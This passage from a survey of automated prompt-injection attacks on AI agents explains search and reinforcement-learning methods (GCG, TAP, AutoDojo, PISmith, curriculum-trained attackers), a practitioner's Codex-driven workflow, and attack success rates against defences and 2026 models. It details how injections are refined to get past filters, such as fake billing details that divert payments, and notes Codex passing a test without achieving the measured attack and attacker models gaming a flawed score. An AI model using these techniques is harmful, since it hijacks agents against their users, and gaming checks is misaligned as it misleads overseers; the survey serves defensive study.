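Developers can even automate listing the places where text enters an agent, because they have its full specification. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's list of tools, notes which ones fetch outside content, and writes ordinary user requests that will make the agent use each of them, such as a request to check unread mail. It then searches the record of the agent's actions for signs of planted instructions. After each discovery, it temporarily blocks that route so that the next round explores others. The program is designed to expose instructions that someone has already planted, and it needs the tool list, control over the user's requests and the record of actions, none of which an outsider normally has.

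Outsiders do have partial substitutes. A public chatbot may reveal details of its own system when asked. Pedro and colleagues found that attackers could get chatbots to give the names of the tables and columns in their databases, which an attacker needs to write a precise command. Many organisations also use the same standard products. The most common plugin in Kaya and colleagues' survey ran on about 4,000 sites in 2024, so an attacker who installs it on a test site can learn how it handles reviews on all of them.

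These substitutes are much less useful against an assistant that a company has built for itself and only its staff can use. They also can't reveal an individual user's settings and data. In the calendar attack from Hofer and colleagues' tests, an attacker who had studied a copy of the office assistant would still not know whether the victim's calendar accepts invitations from strangers, or whether the victim has told the assistant to ask before sending anything. A program could send an invitation to find out, but each test would appear in the victim's calendar.

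## How programs write and improve the injected text

Once a program has somewhere to plant text, it needs wording that the target will obey. It can rarely work this out in advance, so it guesses, observes the result and guesses again. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose: the program writes one or more candidate injections.
2. Score: it runs the target on them and rates the results.
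3. Select: it keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update: it uses the ratings to change how it writes the next batch.

People who attack by hand do much the same. Entrants in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran would submit a text, watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revise it.

Scoring is the hard step to automate well. A yes-or-no check scores every failure as zero, and Nasr and colleagues point out that this essentially turns the search into random guessing. Much of the design of any attack program therefore goes into getting more information from failures.

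### Changing one token at a time

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that researchers first developed for jailbreaking, gets this information from inside the model, so it needs white-box access. The attacker chooses an output y* that would signal success and measures how likely the model is to produce it. If x is the text that the attacker controls and c is everything else the model reads, GCG tries to minimise the loss

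L(x) = −log P(y* | c, x).

The loss falls as y* becomes more likely, even while its probability is still tiny, so the program can compare candidates that all fail. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate how replacing each token would change the loss, tries a batch of promising replacements, and keeps the best one. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG for 800 steps, with 256 replacements at each, on 30 adjustable tokens, half before the attacker's instruction and half after it. GCG typically produces a plain request surrounded by gibberish.

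Choosing y* is harder when the target is an agent, because the tool call the attacker wants has to follow a strict format. In a small preliminary comparison, Hofer and colleagues succeeded in about 13% of runs when they aimed for a sentence in which the agent agrees to do the task, and in about 5% when they aimed for the tool call itself.

Hofer and colleagues also tested whether the gradient helped. They ran GCG again, choosing replacements at random instead of using the gradient and leaving everything else unchanged. On the Slack and office tasks, the random version succeeded in about 33% of runs and the standard version in about 25%. They suggest that small changes in a text affect an agent too erratically for the gradient to be a good guide. If so, an attacker who can read a model's weights gains less from them than would be expected from the mathematics.

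### Searching with an attacker model

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) searches for wording instead of individual tokens and needs only black-box access. An attacker model writes several injections, and the program runs the target agent on each. A third model, the evaluator, rates the agent's response from 1 to 10. An agent that calls the right tool with slightly wrong details gets a higher rating than one that ignores the injection, so even failed injections provide useful feedback. The attacker model then receives the ratings, the agent's replies and its tool calls, and writes several revisions of each surviving candidate. Hofer and colleagues' version kept at most eight candidates per round and ran for at most five rounds.

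Their June 2026 paper compares GCG and TAP on 80 AgentDojo pairs, which combine five user tasks with four injection tasks in each of the benchmark's four settings. For each pair, the researchers ran four searches with each method. They tested every resulting injection six times because an agent may react differently to the same text, which made 24 test runs per pair with each method.

Both methods come in two forms. In the single-task form, the program is given the user's exact request and tailors an injection to it. In the universal form, it develops one text to put around any goal, using 18 practice pairs, and then applies that text to all 80 pairs. The universal form is closer to a real attack, since an outsider seldom knows what the user will ask.

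The table shows the share of test runs that succeeded. Qwen3-4B is a small open model, and GPT-5 was a leading commercial model at the time of the tests. GCG can't search on GPT-5 directly because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's weights.

| Attack | Attacker model | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | none | 23.0% | – |
| GCG, universal | none | 24.1% | – |
| TAP, single-task | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 2.8% |
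| TAP, single-task | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 0.4% |
| TAP, universal | GPT-5 | 45.2% | 4.7% |

With GPT-5 as the attacker model, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG without access to any weights. Hofer and colleagues conclude that an injection's meaning matters more than its exact tokens. But when GPT-5-mini wrote the injections, universal TAP did much worse than universal GCG. Writing one text that works for many requests seems to take more skill than tailoring a text to a known request. On Qwen3-4B, the stronger attacker model multiplied the success of universal attacks by 4.2 but that of single-task attacks by only 1.2. An attacker could therefore improve a universal attack considerably by switching to a better model.

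The two TAP rates on GPT-5 are almost identical, but the universal version's successes were spread over more pairs. Universal TAP broke 30% of the pairs at least once over its four searches, while single-task TAP broke about 14%. The universal version succeeded in roughly four of the 24 runs on each of the 24 pairs it broke, and the tailored version in roughly eight of the 24 runs on each of 11 pairs. An attacker who doesn't care which targets are compromised would prefer the universal text, even though any single attempt is very likely to fail.

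However, universal injections do not always work in unfamiliar kinds of applications. The researchers tested this by leaving the travel setting out of the practice pairs. In that setting, universal TAP did almost as well as elsewhere on Qwen3-4B but never succeeded on GPT-5.

Success also varied with the setting, and some of it did not depend on automation. On Qwen3-4B, single-task TAP succeeded in about 67% of the Slack runs. But a bare instruction with no escape text already worked in about a quarter of Slack tests and a fifth of banking tests, though it almost never worked in the other two settings. Attacks succeeded least often against the office assistant, where universal GCG did at least as well as TAP.

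TAP was also faster. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours on average, against 1.5 hours for GCG on a high-end graphics processor. A universal search took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 with GCG. GCG might do better with much more computing time, which Hofer and colleagues didn't test. The agents they attacked had no added defences.

### Keeping a pool of candidates

TAP develops its candidates along separate branches, whereas an evolutionary search keeps its candidates in a common pool so that the attacker model can combine their ideas. In each round of the version that Nasr and colleagues used, the program showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a mixture of high-scoring and randomly chosen past attempts, together with comments and a rating from a critic model, and asked for eight new injections. To stop near-copies from filling the pool, the program grouped candidates by length and by how much they differed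 from the others, and kept the best in each group. A simpler version did slightly worse in a few settings, but the researchers doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

AutoDojo, the evolutionary program by Ma and colleagues, has no critic model and learns only whether its injections succeed. It works on one goal and one place to plant text at a time. Its ranked list, or leaderboard, begins with published attacks, and each round then has three steps:

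1. Diagnosis: the attacker model studies the five best entries and makes a specific recommendation for the next injection.
2. Generation: the model writes one new injection. It usually changes one element of a strong entry, combines two entries, or rewrites one to match the surrounding document. If recent changes have brought no improvement, the program makes it switch strategy.
3. Feedback: the program plants the new injection, runs the agent, and adds the result to the leaderboard.

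After six rounds, the program returns the best injection it has written. The score for an injection x is

S_C(x) = Σ_{c∈C} 1[the agent carries out goal g in case c, given x],

where C is a set of different user requests that all lead the agent to read the same planted text. The bracket equals 1 if the attack succeeds in that case and 0 if it fails. Suppose that eight requests make a travel agent read the same hotel review, and the agent obeys the injection in three of them. The score is 3. Adding up yes-or-no results in this way gives the program a scale, so it can distinguish an injection that works reliably from one that worked once by luck. It also favours texts that don't depend on a particular request.

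Ma and colleagues protected agents with PIGuard, a classifier that deletes sentences it takes for injections. PIGuard stopped AgentDojo's standard static attack in every test case, but AutoDojo succeeded in 28.0% of cases on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. AutoDojo succeeded less often on newer models, in 8.2% of cases on DeepSeek-v4-Pro and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The choice of attacker model mattered less for AutoDojo than for universal TAP. Against the GPT-4o-mini agent with PIGuard, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 28.0%, DeepSeek-v4-Flash 26.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Pro 24.9%. AutoDojo starts from injections that already work somewhere, which may leave less for the attacker model to invent.

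AutoDojo's revisions don't always help. On the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases and the static attack in 58.6%. Ma and colleagues explain that blunt commands work well when nothing blocks them, and that their program is not allowed to return one of its starting texts unchanged. A real attacker would have no such rule and could use whichever text scored best.

### When escape and payload merge

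GCG and universal TAP keep the attacker's goal fixed and search only for an escape to put around it. The attacker can then swap in a different goal without repeating the search. Single-task TAP and AutoDojo write the entire message and can merge the escape with the payload.

The successful injections suggest that well-trained targets push attackers towards merging their task with the user's. Hofer and colleagues found that TAP often succeeded against Qwen3-4B on its first try, with a text that claimed authority and ordered the agent to abandon the user's task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders. It also tended to ask the user for clarification, which defeats an attack that relies on the agent acting alone. The injections that worked on GPT-5 presented the attacker's action as part of an ordinary document, or as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task.

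In an AutoDojo example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks a banking assistant to pay a bill saved in a file that an attacker can edit. The static attack tries to steal the money by adding an instruction addressed to the assistant, but PIGuard deletes most of it. AutoDojo instead writes payment details and a billing notice that name the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard deletes none of this text, and the assistant pays the attacker and reports the bill as settled.

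In this case it is hard to say where the escape ends, because the agent reads the text as information about a bill, which is what the user wanted, and wrongly trusts it about where to send the money. The method works best when the user lets the document determine most of what the agent does. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by the PIGuard filter, AutoDojo succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever some text said, such as the tasks on a to-do list, and in 17.3% of cases where the user specified both the action and its details. The first group contains only 24 cases, but Ma and colleagues found the same tendency with other filters.

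### Training the attacker

The methods described so far leave the attacker model as it is and search again for each new target or goal. Reinforcement learning changes the model's own weights, so that it gets better at writing injections in general. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the model can write an injection for a new case without another search.

Most of these programs use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker model writes a group of K injections for the same case, and each earns a reward r, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

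A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes injections with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one of 16 injections succeeds, its A is about +3.9 and the A of each failure is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

*Climbing the Hill* calculates how often this happens. If each injection succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

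1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

With groups of 16, about 15% of groups are informative when s is 1%, but only 0.16% when s is 0.01%. If the untrained attacker never beats a target, no groups are informative, however long the training lasts.

RL-Hammer, an attacker from 2025, trains against an undefended model and a defended one together so that it has some successes to learn from. *Learning to Inject* instead changes the reward by comparing each new text with the best one so far, which lets its program rank failures against one another. It also rewards injections that let the agent finish the user's task, since a user is less likely to notice an attack if the requested work gets done.

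Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, identify another problem, which arises when successes are rare but do occur. The attacker model starts to copy the few injections that worked, its output becomes repetitive, and it stops exploring before it has found anything that works broadly. PISmith counters this by rewarding variety, but only when variety falls below a set level, because a constant reward would push the model into writing nonsense. It also gives rare successes extra weight. When the average reward r̄ is below a threshold τ, the program multiplies the A of each success by

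γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1)(τ − r̄)/τ.

When γ_max is 5, a success counts almost five times as much if nearly every attempt fails, and three times as much if r̄ is half of τ. Both adjustments shrink as the attacker improves. Yin and colleagues report that their attack had higher success rates than seven others, including RL-Hammer.

Giving successes extra weight doesn't help if the attacker never succeeds. In *Climbing the Hill*, published six months later by some of the same researchers, PISmith and RL-Hammer both scored 0% against two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The paper's solution is to train one attacker, a small open model with four billion parameters, on increasingly resistant targets, starting with GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. Before each move, the researchers check that the attacker already beats the next target at least occasionally.

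They tested the result on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 cases that involve shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Against Luna, 69.6% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 93.8% of cases within ten attempts. Against Terra, the figures were 18.3% and 45.0%. The attacker trained only on GitHub cases and did best on those, but it still broke 31.7% of the shopping cases against Terra within ten attempts.

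Success depended heavily on the intermediate targets. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano before training on Luna cut the success rate within ten attempts on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. Going straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra cut success on Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. To copy this method, an attacker therefore needs access to a suitable series of models as well as the final target.

Nasr and colleagues combined training with search. Their attacker model had five rounds to revise each injection in response to the target's output, and the program trained it on the best score from those rounds. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the model's first attempts were simple and all failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a text that exploited details of the defence. Against other defences, its scores rose gradually.

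Trained attackers aren't necessarily stronger than programs that only search. Ma and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and PISmith on the schedules published for each and tested them on the GPT-4o-mini agent. AutoDojo, which only searches, did better against eight of the ten defences. However, GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak target. On models that resist almost every first attempt, most of the scores on AutoDojo's leaderboard would also be zero.

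### What makes the loop fail

TAP's search depends on its evaluator's ratings, which give it more information than a yes-or-no check but are often wrong. Hofer and colleagues compared their evaluator, GPT-5-mini, with AgentDojo's own checks. The evaluator recognised every real success but also counted many failures as successes. Of the injections it judged successful, only 52.3% had worked on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% on GPT-5. Its overall accuracy on GPT-5 was still 85.9%, because most attacks on GPT-5 fail and it identified most of those failures correctly.

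The evaluator's errors come partly from its design. It scored only the agent's first response and gave high marks for an intention to obey, so an agent that said it would send an email but never did could be counted as hijacked. The search stopped once the score was high enough, so a false success could end it with an injection that didn't work. A more accurate evaluator might therefore make TAP more dangerous even with the same attacker model.

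Attacker models can also learn to exploit a flawed score. Nasr and colleagues describe an experiment in which the attacker model could choose a phrase and had to get the target to repeat it. The score measured how likely the target was to produce the phrase. The attacker learned to raise this likelihood by writing a string many times, since language models tend to continue repetitions. The resulting high scores gave no information about the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

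More information doesn't always improve the search. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo's attacker model the reason for each failure and the PIGuard filter's internal scores, its success rate against the GPT-4o-mini agent fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. With feedback showing that the filter was catching its injections, the model focused on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent no longer acted on.

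The attacker model may also refuse. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, about 47% of recorded outcomes were at first empty texts or refusals. They later reduced this to about 23%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini. Sometimes the attacker model wrote an injection in the required format but included a warning to the target that the text was malicious. Safety training therefore wastes some of an attacker's effort, but TAP still worked.

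### How one practitioner automated the work

Guy, who works at the security company SpecterOps, built his workflow from the coding agent Codex and two short scripts. He targeted an assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later Sonnet 4.6. The assistant could search his Notion notes, run commands on his computer and fetch web pages. He wanted text in one of the notes to make the assistant collect information and send it to an outside server.

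Testing by hand was slow, and the results were hard to interpret. When an injection worked once and then failed repeatedly, he couldn't tell whether the model had detected it, the wording was poor or the result was due to chance. The automated version used two scripts. One planted an injection in the note, asked the assistant a fixed question, recorded the response and cleaned up. The other ran a simplified version of the assistant that answered one question and exited. Codex read the results and wrote the next batch of injections.

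Codex's performance declined as its record of earlier attempts grew. Guy therefore divided the work among three agents: one wrote injections, one analysed the results, and one ran the tests and decided when to move on. They passed information through files, including a list of features that successful injections had in common. The files also let him stop the process and resume it later.

His stages of increasing difficulty dealt with the lack of early successes much as *Climbing the Hill* did, but they made the goal harder instead of the target. The first goal was to make the assistant repeat a harmless word. Later goals added encoding the user's question and contacting a server, and each stage reused what had worked before. In one documented run against Sonnet 4.5, the program tested 440 injections in two to three hours, without the goal of running commands. In the first batch, 32 of 40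 injections got the assistant to repeat the word. Contacting the server took six batches. The final stage, which required sending the encoded question to the server, succeeded six times in its first batch.

The workflow found ordinary sentences that worked for the harder goals on both models. Guy had struggled to find these by hand and had relied on official-looking headings and commands instead. Sonnet 4.6 was quicker to flag claims of authority and explicit tool commands, but softer wording got past it, which fits what Hofer and colleagues saw with GPT-5.

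Guy ran into the same failures as the researchers. The public version of GPT-5.4 refused so often that it delayed the work, and his results come from a version with reduced guardrails that OpenAI provides through a trusted-access programme. Codex also passed one of his tests without achieving the attack it was meant to measure. The test was supposed to detect whether the assistant had run a command that shows the current user's name, but it only checked whether the name appeared in the output. Codex wrote an injection that told the assistant to print the name, and Guy had to write a stricter check.

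He also checked the logs, because the program sometimes produced batches of nearly identical injections. The layout of the note affected the results too. One injection worked when he split it into several Notion blocks but consistently failed as a single block. A program that tests its wording outside the application where the text will appear could miss such differences.

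## How many attempts a working injection takes

Guy's workflow tested 440 injections against only one assistant, so experiments on many scenarios and several models give a more general count. In these experiments, an automated search can break one agent in about a dozen attempts but hardly ever breaks another, even after several hundred. Most of the difference comes from the target model, and some comes from how researchers count, because a common average leaves out failed searches.

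### The evolutionary search of 2025

Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the Slack, travel and office settings, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario, or about 100 rounds of eight injections. The table gives some of the results. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard text, and both success rates are shares of scenarios.

| Target model | Defence | Static attack | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
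|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

PIGuard is the filter that Ma and colleagues also tested. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the fetched text. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special delimiters. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the fetched text. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call because it probably came from the fetched text.

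Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries, so it usually succeeded by its second round. GCG, which changes one token at a time, needs far more attempts. Nasr and colleagues note that its original form tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a 20-token string. Each trial takes less compute than a full agent run, but an outsider could hardly run that many on someone else's system.

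The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Across seven defences and no defence, the median number of attempts was between 13 and 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini. The static attack didn't break GPT-5 Mini in any configuration, so a developer who had tested only that attack would have concluded that the model was immune. But the search broke it in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the configuration.

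The search was helped by feedback from several of the filters, which returned their verdict and confidence score after each attempt. It also succeeded more often when the attacker model knew how the defence worked. On the open model Llama-3.3 70B, the search broke 76% of scenarios protected by MELON without that knowledge, and 95% when the attacker model had MELON's published description and code. The researchers' full table lists the 95% figure, so the MELON result for GPT-5 Mini probably also comes from an attacker with that information.

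Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries and gained little from the remaining 600. Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in several parallel searches than in one long one, because results vary a lot between runs and each scenario got only one. They believe this would bring a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not try it. They aimed to find out whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence at all, rather than how hard it is to break, and left more efficient attacks to later work.

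### What the median leaves out

The medians in the table include only the scenarios that the search broke, because a scenario that survived all 800 queries has no first success to count. This can make a resistant target look quick to break.

If every attempt on a scenario has the same chance p, success within k attempts again has probability

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Setting S(k) to one half and solving for k gives k = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p). At p = 5%, k is about 13.5, so the attacker has an even chance of success by the 14th attempt.

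Now suppose that p is 5% in 60% of the scenarios and zero in the other 40%. The median among the successes is still 14, because the hopeless scenarios don't enter into it. The share of all scenarios broken within k attempts is

S(k) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.95^k),

which reaches 50% only when 0.95^k has fallen to one sixth, at the 35th attempt. If the vulnerable share were 49% instead of 60%, the median among successes would remain 14, but no number of attempts would break half of the scenarios.

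GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting resembles this last case. The search broke only 47% of the scenarios within 800 queries, and half of those took more than 73 queries, so it had broken about 24% of all scenarios by that point. Halving the success rate works the same way for every row of the table. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search had broken half of all scenarios by query 13. On GPT-5 Mini, it had broken about 38% by query 58 with no defense and about 36% by query 110 with MELON.

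The median number of attempts can fall even when a defense lowers the success rate. When Nasr and colleagues added Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, to GPT-5 Mini, the success rate fell from 75% to 69% and the median fell from 58 to 38. The defense probably didn't help the attacker. Some of the slowest successes may have become failures, which the median excludes, or the change may be chance, given how much the runs vary. Success rates at several fixed numbers of attempts would avoid the problem because they include every scenario.

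In the same example, an attacker with many targets who makes one attempt on each scenario succeeds 3% of the time, or once in 33 attempts. An attacker who makes up to 100 attempts on each scenario breaks nearly all of the 60% that are vulnerable, but wastes 100 attempts on every scenario that isn't, which raises the average to about 87 attempts per success. Trying each target once is therefore more efficient for an attacker who learns nothing from failure and doesn't care who the victims are. Persistence makes sense when the attacker wants a particular victim, or when failures help to improve the next attempt.

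### Why the chance of success changes

The formula assumes a constant p, but an attack program that works as intended should do better on its tenth attempt than on its first. A more general version is

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k),

where p_i is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. If p starts at 1% and stays there, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of success. If it starts at 1% and feedback raises it by one percentage point each time, ten attempts give 43%.

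Across a set of scenarios, the average chance of success per attempt falls because the easy scenarios are broken first, leaving later attempts to be made on the ones that resisted. The security firm Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, show how strong this effect is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A constant chance of 4.7% per attempt would give 38% within ten attempts, which is fairly close to the actual rate, but 99% within 100. The last 90 attempts broke only 44% of the cases that had survived the first ten, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 0.65% per attempt, roughly a seventh of the initial rate.

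A single-attempt success rate therefore poorly predicts how often a persistent attacker will succeed. The formula overestimates success when the scenarios differ greatly in difficulty and underestimates it when the attacker learns quickly.

### Four attack programs on the same models

The most detailed recent counts come from *AutoPI*, a November 2026 paper by Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis, who also wrote the survey of attack techniques. They ran their own program, also called AutoPI, and three others against both an open model (Qwen3.6-35B) and a commercial one (Claude Haiku 5.5).

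AutoPI works from a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, such as making it look like a system message or giving the agent a social reason to comply. It can use up to three phases on each scenario:

1. Start: the program tries a fixed text, which on AgentDojo is the benchmark's standard attack.
2. Explore: an attacker model writes one short injection for each entry in the catalogue.
3. Exploit: the attacker model rewrites the injections that failed, keeping to the same method of construction. In a separate role as judge, the same model reads what the agent did and reports why each attempt failed, for instance because the agent treated the text as data.

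The attacker model also sees the document where its text will appear, so it can match the style. Normally the program stops at the first success. In one test, a user asks an agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted on Slack, and the attacker wants the agent to send another colleague a phishing link. A text that imitated an error message succeeded on the seventh attempt.

Damianakis and Psounis compared two main settings. The catalogue setting uses all three phases and rewrites each failed entry three times, for at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts. The rewriting setting skips the catalogue and produces up to 600 new versions of the starting text, for at most 601 attempts.

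Two of the rival programs were prepared in advance. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* was trained, and PIMiner collected a library of strategies by attacking Qwen3.6-35B itself on AgentDojo. Because some programs use much more computation per attempt than others, the researchers gave each of them roughly as much computation as AutoPI's full catalogue run used and counted how many attempts that allowed. The table shows the share of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios that each program broke on Qwen3.6-35B.

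| Attack program | Prepared in advance | First attempt | Within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* | yes | 42.6% | 84.1% in 41 attempts |
| PIMiner | yes | 31.9% | 57.3% in 32 attempts |
| AutoPI, rewriting | no | 10.4% | 68.2% in 601 attempts |
| AutoPI, catalogue | no | 10.4% | 42.9% in 529 attempts |

AutoPI's rewriting run used only three quarters of the budget. AutoDojo, the fourth program, doesn't support the office setting. On the other three, it broke 62.2% of scenarios, compared with 86.9% for AutoPI's rewriting, even though AutoDojo used about three times its share of computation.

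Training gave the attacker a large head start, and its first injection broke almost as many scenarios as AutoPI's catalogue did with 529. Its results also show clearly how much scenarios differ, because it writes all its injections for a scenario before the first one is tested and so can't learn from failures. If every scenario had a 42.6% chance of being broken at each attempt, the attacker would have broken more than 84.1% of them by the fourth attempt. In fact it had broken 84.1% after 41 attempts and 87.4% after 100. Most of the scenarios still unbroken after 41 attempts were in the office setting, where the attacker had broken 75.2%, compared with 96.9% in the other settings.

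Some scenarios may have gone unbroken because the agent couldn't carry out the attacker's goal, rather than because the model resisted the injection. To check for this, Damianakis and Psounis gave Qwen3.6-35B each goal directly, as an ordinary user request, 50 times. If the agent can't carry out a goal even then, no injection will make it succeed. Few other experiments include this check, so readers tend to assume that the highest possible success rate is 100%.

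The starting text also matters. With 529 attempts each, rewriting AgentDojo's standard attack broke 67.0% of scenarios and working through the catalogue broke 42.9%. But people wrote that standard attack for AgentDojo. On IPI Arena, a different benchmark of 41 scenarios, the same text broke none. Rewriting it 528 times then broke 12, and the catalogue broke 14. The 67.0% on AgentDojo therefore depends partly on human work done before the first attempt.

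A budget of attempts is also only an upper limit on how many injections get tested. On IPI Arena, the attacker model refused some of the goals, and 24% of AutoPI's attempts in the exploring phase produced no usable text. Scenarios that were never broken were tested 378 times on average, rather than the full 529.

### A model that hardly gives way

Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted every attack in nearly all of the 97 AgentDojo scenarios sampled. The static text succeeded in four (4.1%). AutoPI's catalogue succeeded in six (6.2%) after up to 529 attempts per scenario, so about 44,500 agent runs added two scenarios. Rewriting the static text up to 600 times also succeeded in six. The trained attacker and PIMiner each succeeded in five.

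The abstract of *AutoPI* correctly describes this as a success rate 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is six scenarios instead of five, or six instead of four among the 57 that AutoDojo could attempt. AutoDojo's four successes all came from the same text, which stated the attacker's goal and nothing else. A few scenarios are evidently easy, and searching helped very little with the rest.

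This is a large change from GPT-5 Mini, which the static text never broke and the 2025 search broke in three quarters of scenarios. But the two experiments also used different attacker models. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, with its maximum reasoning allowance. AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B with reasoning switched off, chosen so that others could reproduce the results without paying for a commercial model. Qwen3.6-35B uses about three billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. Hofer and colleagues found that a better attacker model made a big difference to universal attacks, so a stronger one might do better against Haiku 5.5. Damianakis and Psounis didn't vary the attacker model, and they couldn't include GPT-Red because it is unreleased.

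They also did not attack the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because running four programs for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. The results don't show how well the best targets resist injection or how well the best attackers perform.

In a smaller test, the researchers added a defence that controls what the agent may do, then retried injections that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B, once each and unchanged. Across 351 scenarios, 7.7% of the injections still worked with the defence Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. An attacker who adapted the injections or made more attempts could expect at least these rates. The defences also lowered the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

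### Results from the AI companies

Developers of leading models now publish some success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the testing document Anthropic released with the model in February 2026. Against an agent operating a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded. The number of attempts an injection takes can therefore depend on what the agent is doing, even when the model is the same.

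These figures also fit the pattern of easy and hard scenarios. A constant chance of 17.8% would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

Later Claude models did much better. In Gray Swan's general test of prompt injection, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of them all, at 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so this is a rough guide at best.

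Anthropic's summaries for its other 2026 models describe progress in relative terms. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in September it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the document. These rankings show that the targets are improving, but estimating how long an attacker would need requires success rates at a stated number of attempts.

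The success rate also depends on how testers produce the attempts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use a benchmark whose public release is called IPI Arena. *AutoPI* points out that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the benchmark's public competition, so 15 attempts are 15 texts that people had already written. A low success rate shows that the model resists those texts, including ones that once fooled other models, but the test doesn't measure how the model would respond to an attacker who revised the text after each failure.

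Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, lists an adaptive attack on coding agents that succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% on Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The summary doesn't make clear whether 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked or the share of single attempts that worked. If it is the share of scenarios, the model is close to immune in this test. If it is the share of attempts, and the successes were spread evenly over the scenarios, then at least one attempt would have worked in 56% of scenarios (1 − 0.9959^200). The true figure would be lower if a few weak scenarios accounted for most of the successes.

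Google's results show that a general search can miss a weakness that a narrower one finds. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 describes adaptive attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an attacker free to use any technique broke 40% of the scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to making the planted text look like a separate turn in the conversation broke 64% of the same scenarios. The first attacker could have used that technique too, but spent its attempts on others. A success rate at 150 attempts therefore depends partly on which techniques the attacker tried, and a model that withstands 150 attempts of one kind may fail quickly against another.

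*Climbing the Hill* provides figures for OpenAI's models from outside the company. Its trained attacker broke 18.3% of cases against GPT-5.6 Terra with one attempt and 45.0% with ten. If every attempt had the same 18.3% chance of success, ten attempts would have broken 87%. Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 faced different benchmarks, so the much higher rate on Terra doesn't prove that Terra is weaker. But it does show that not every leading model of 2026 resists an attacker with a handful of attempts.

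### Queries, hours, money and training

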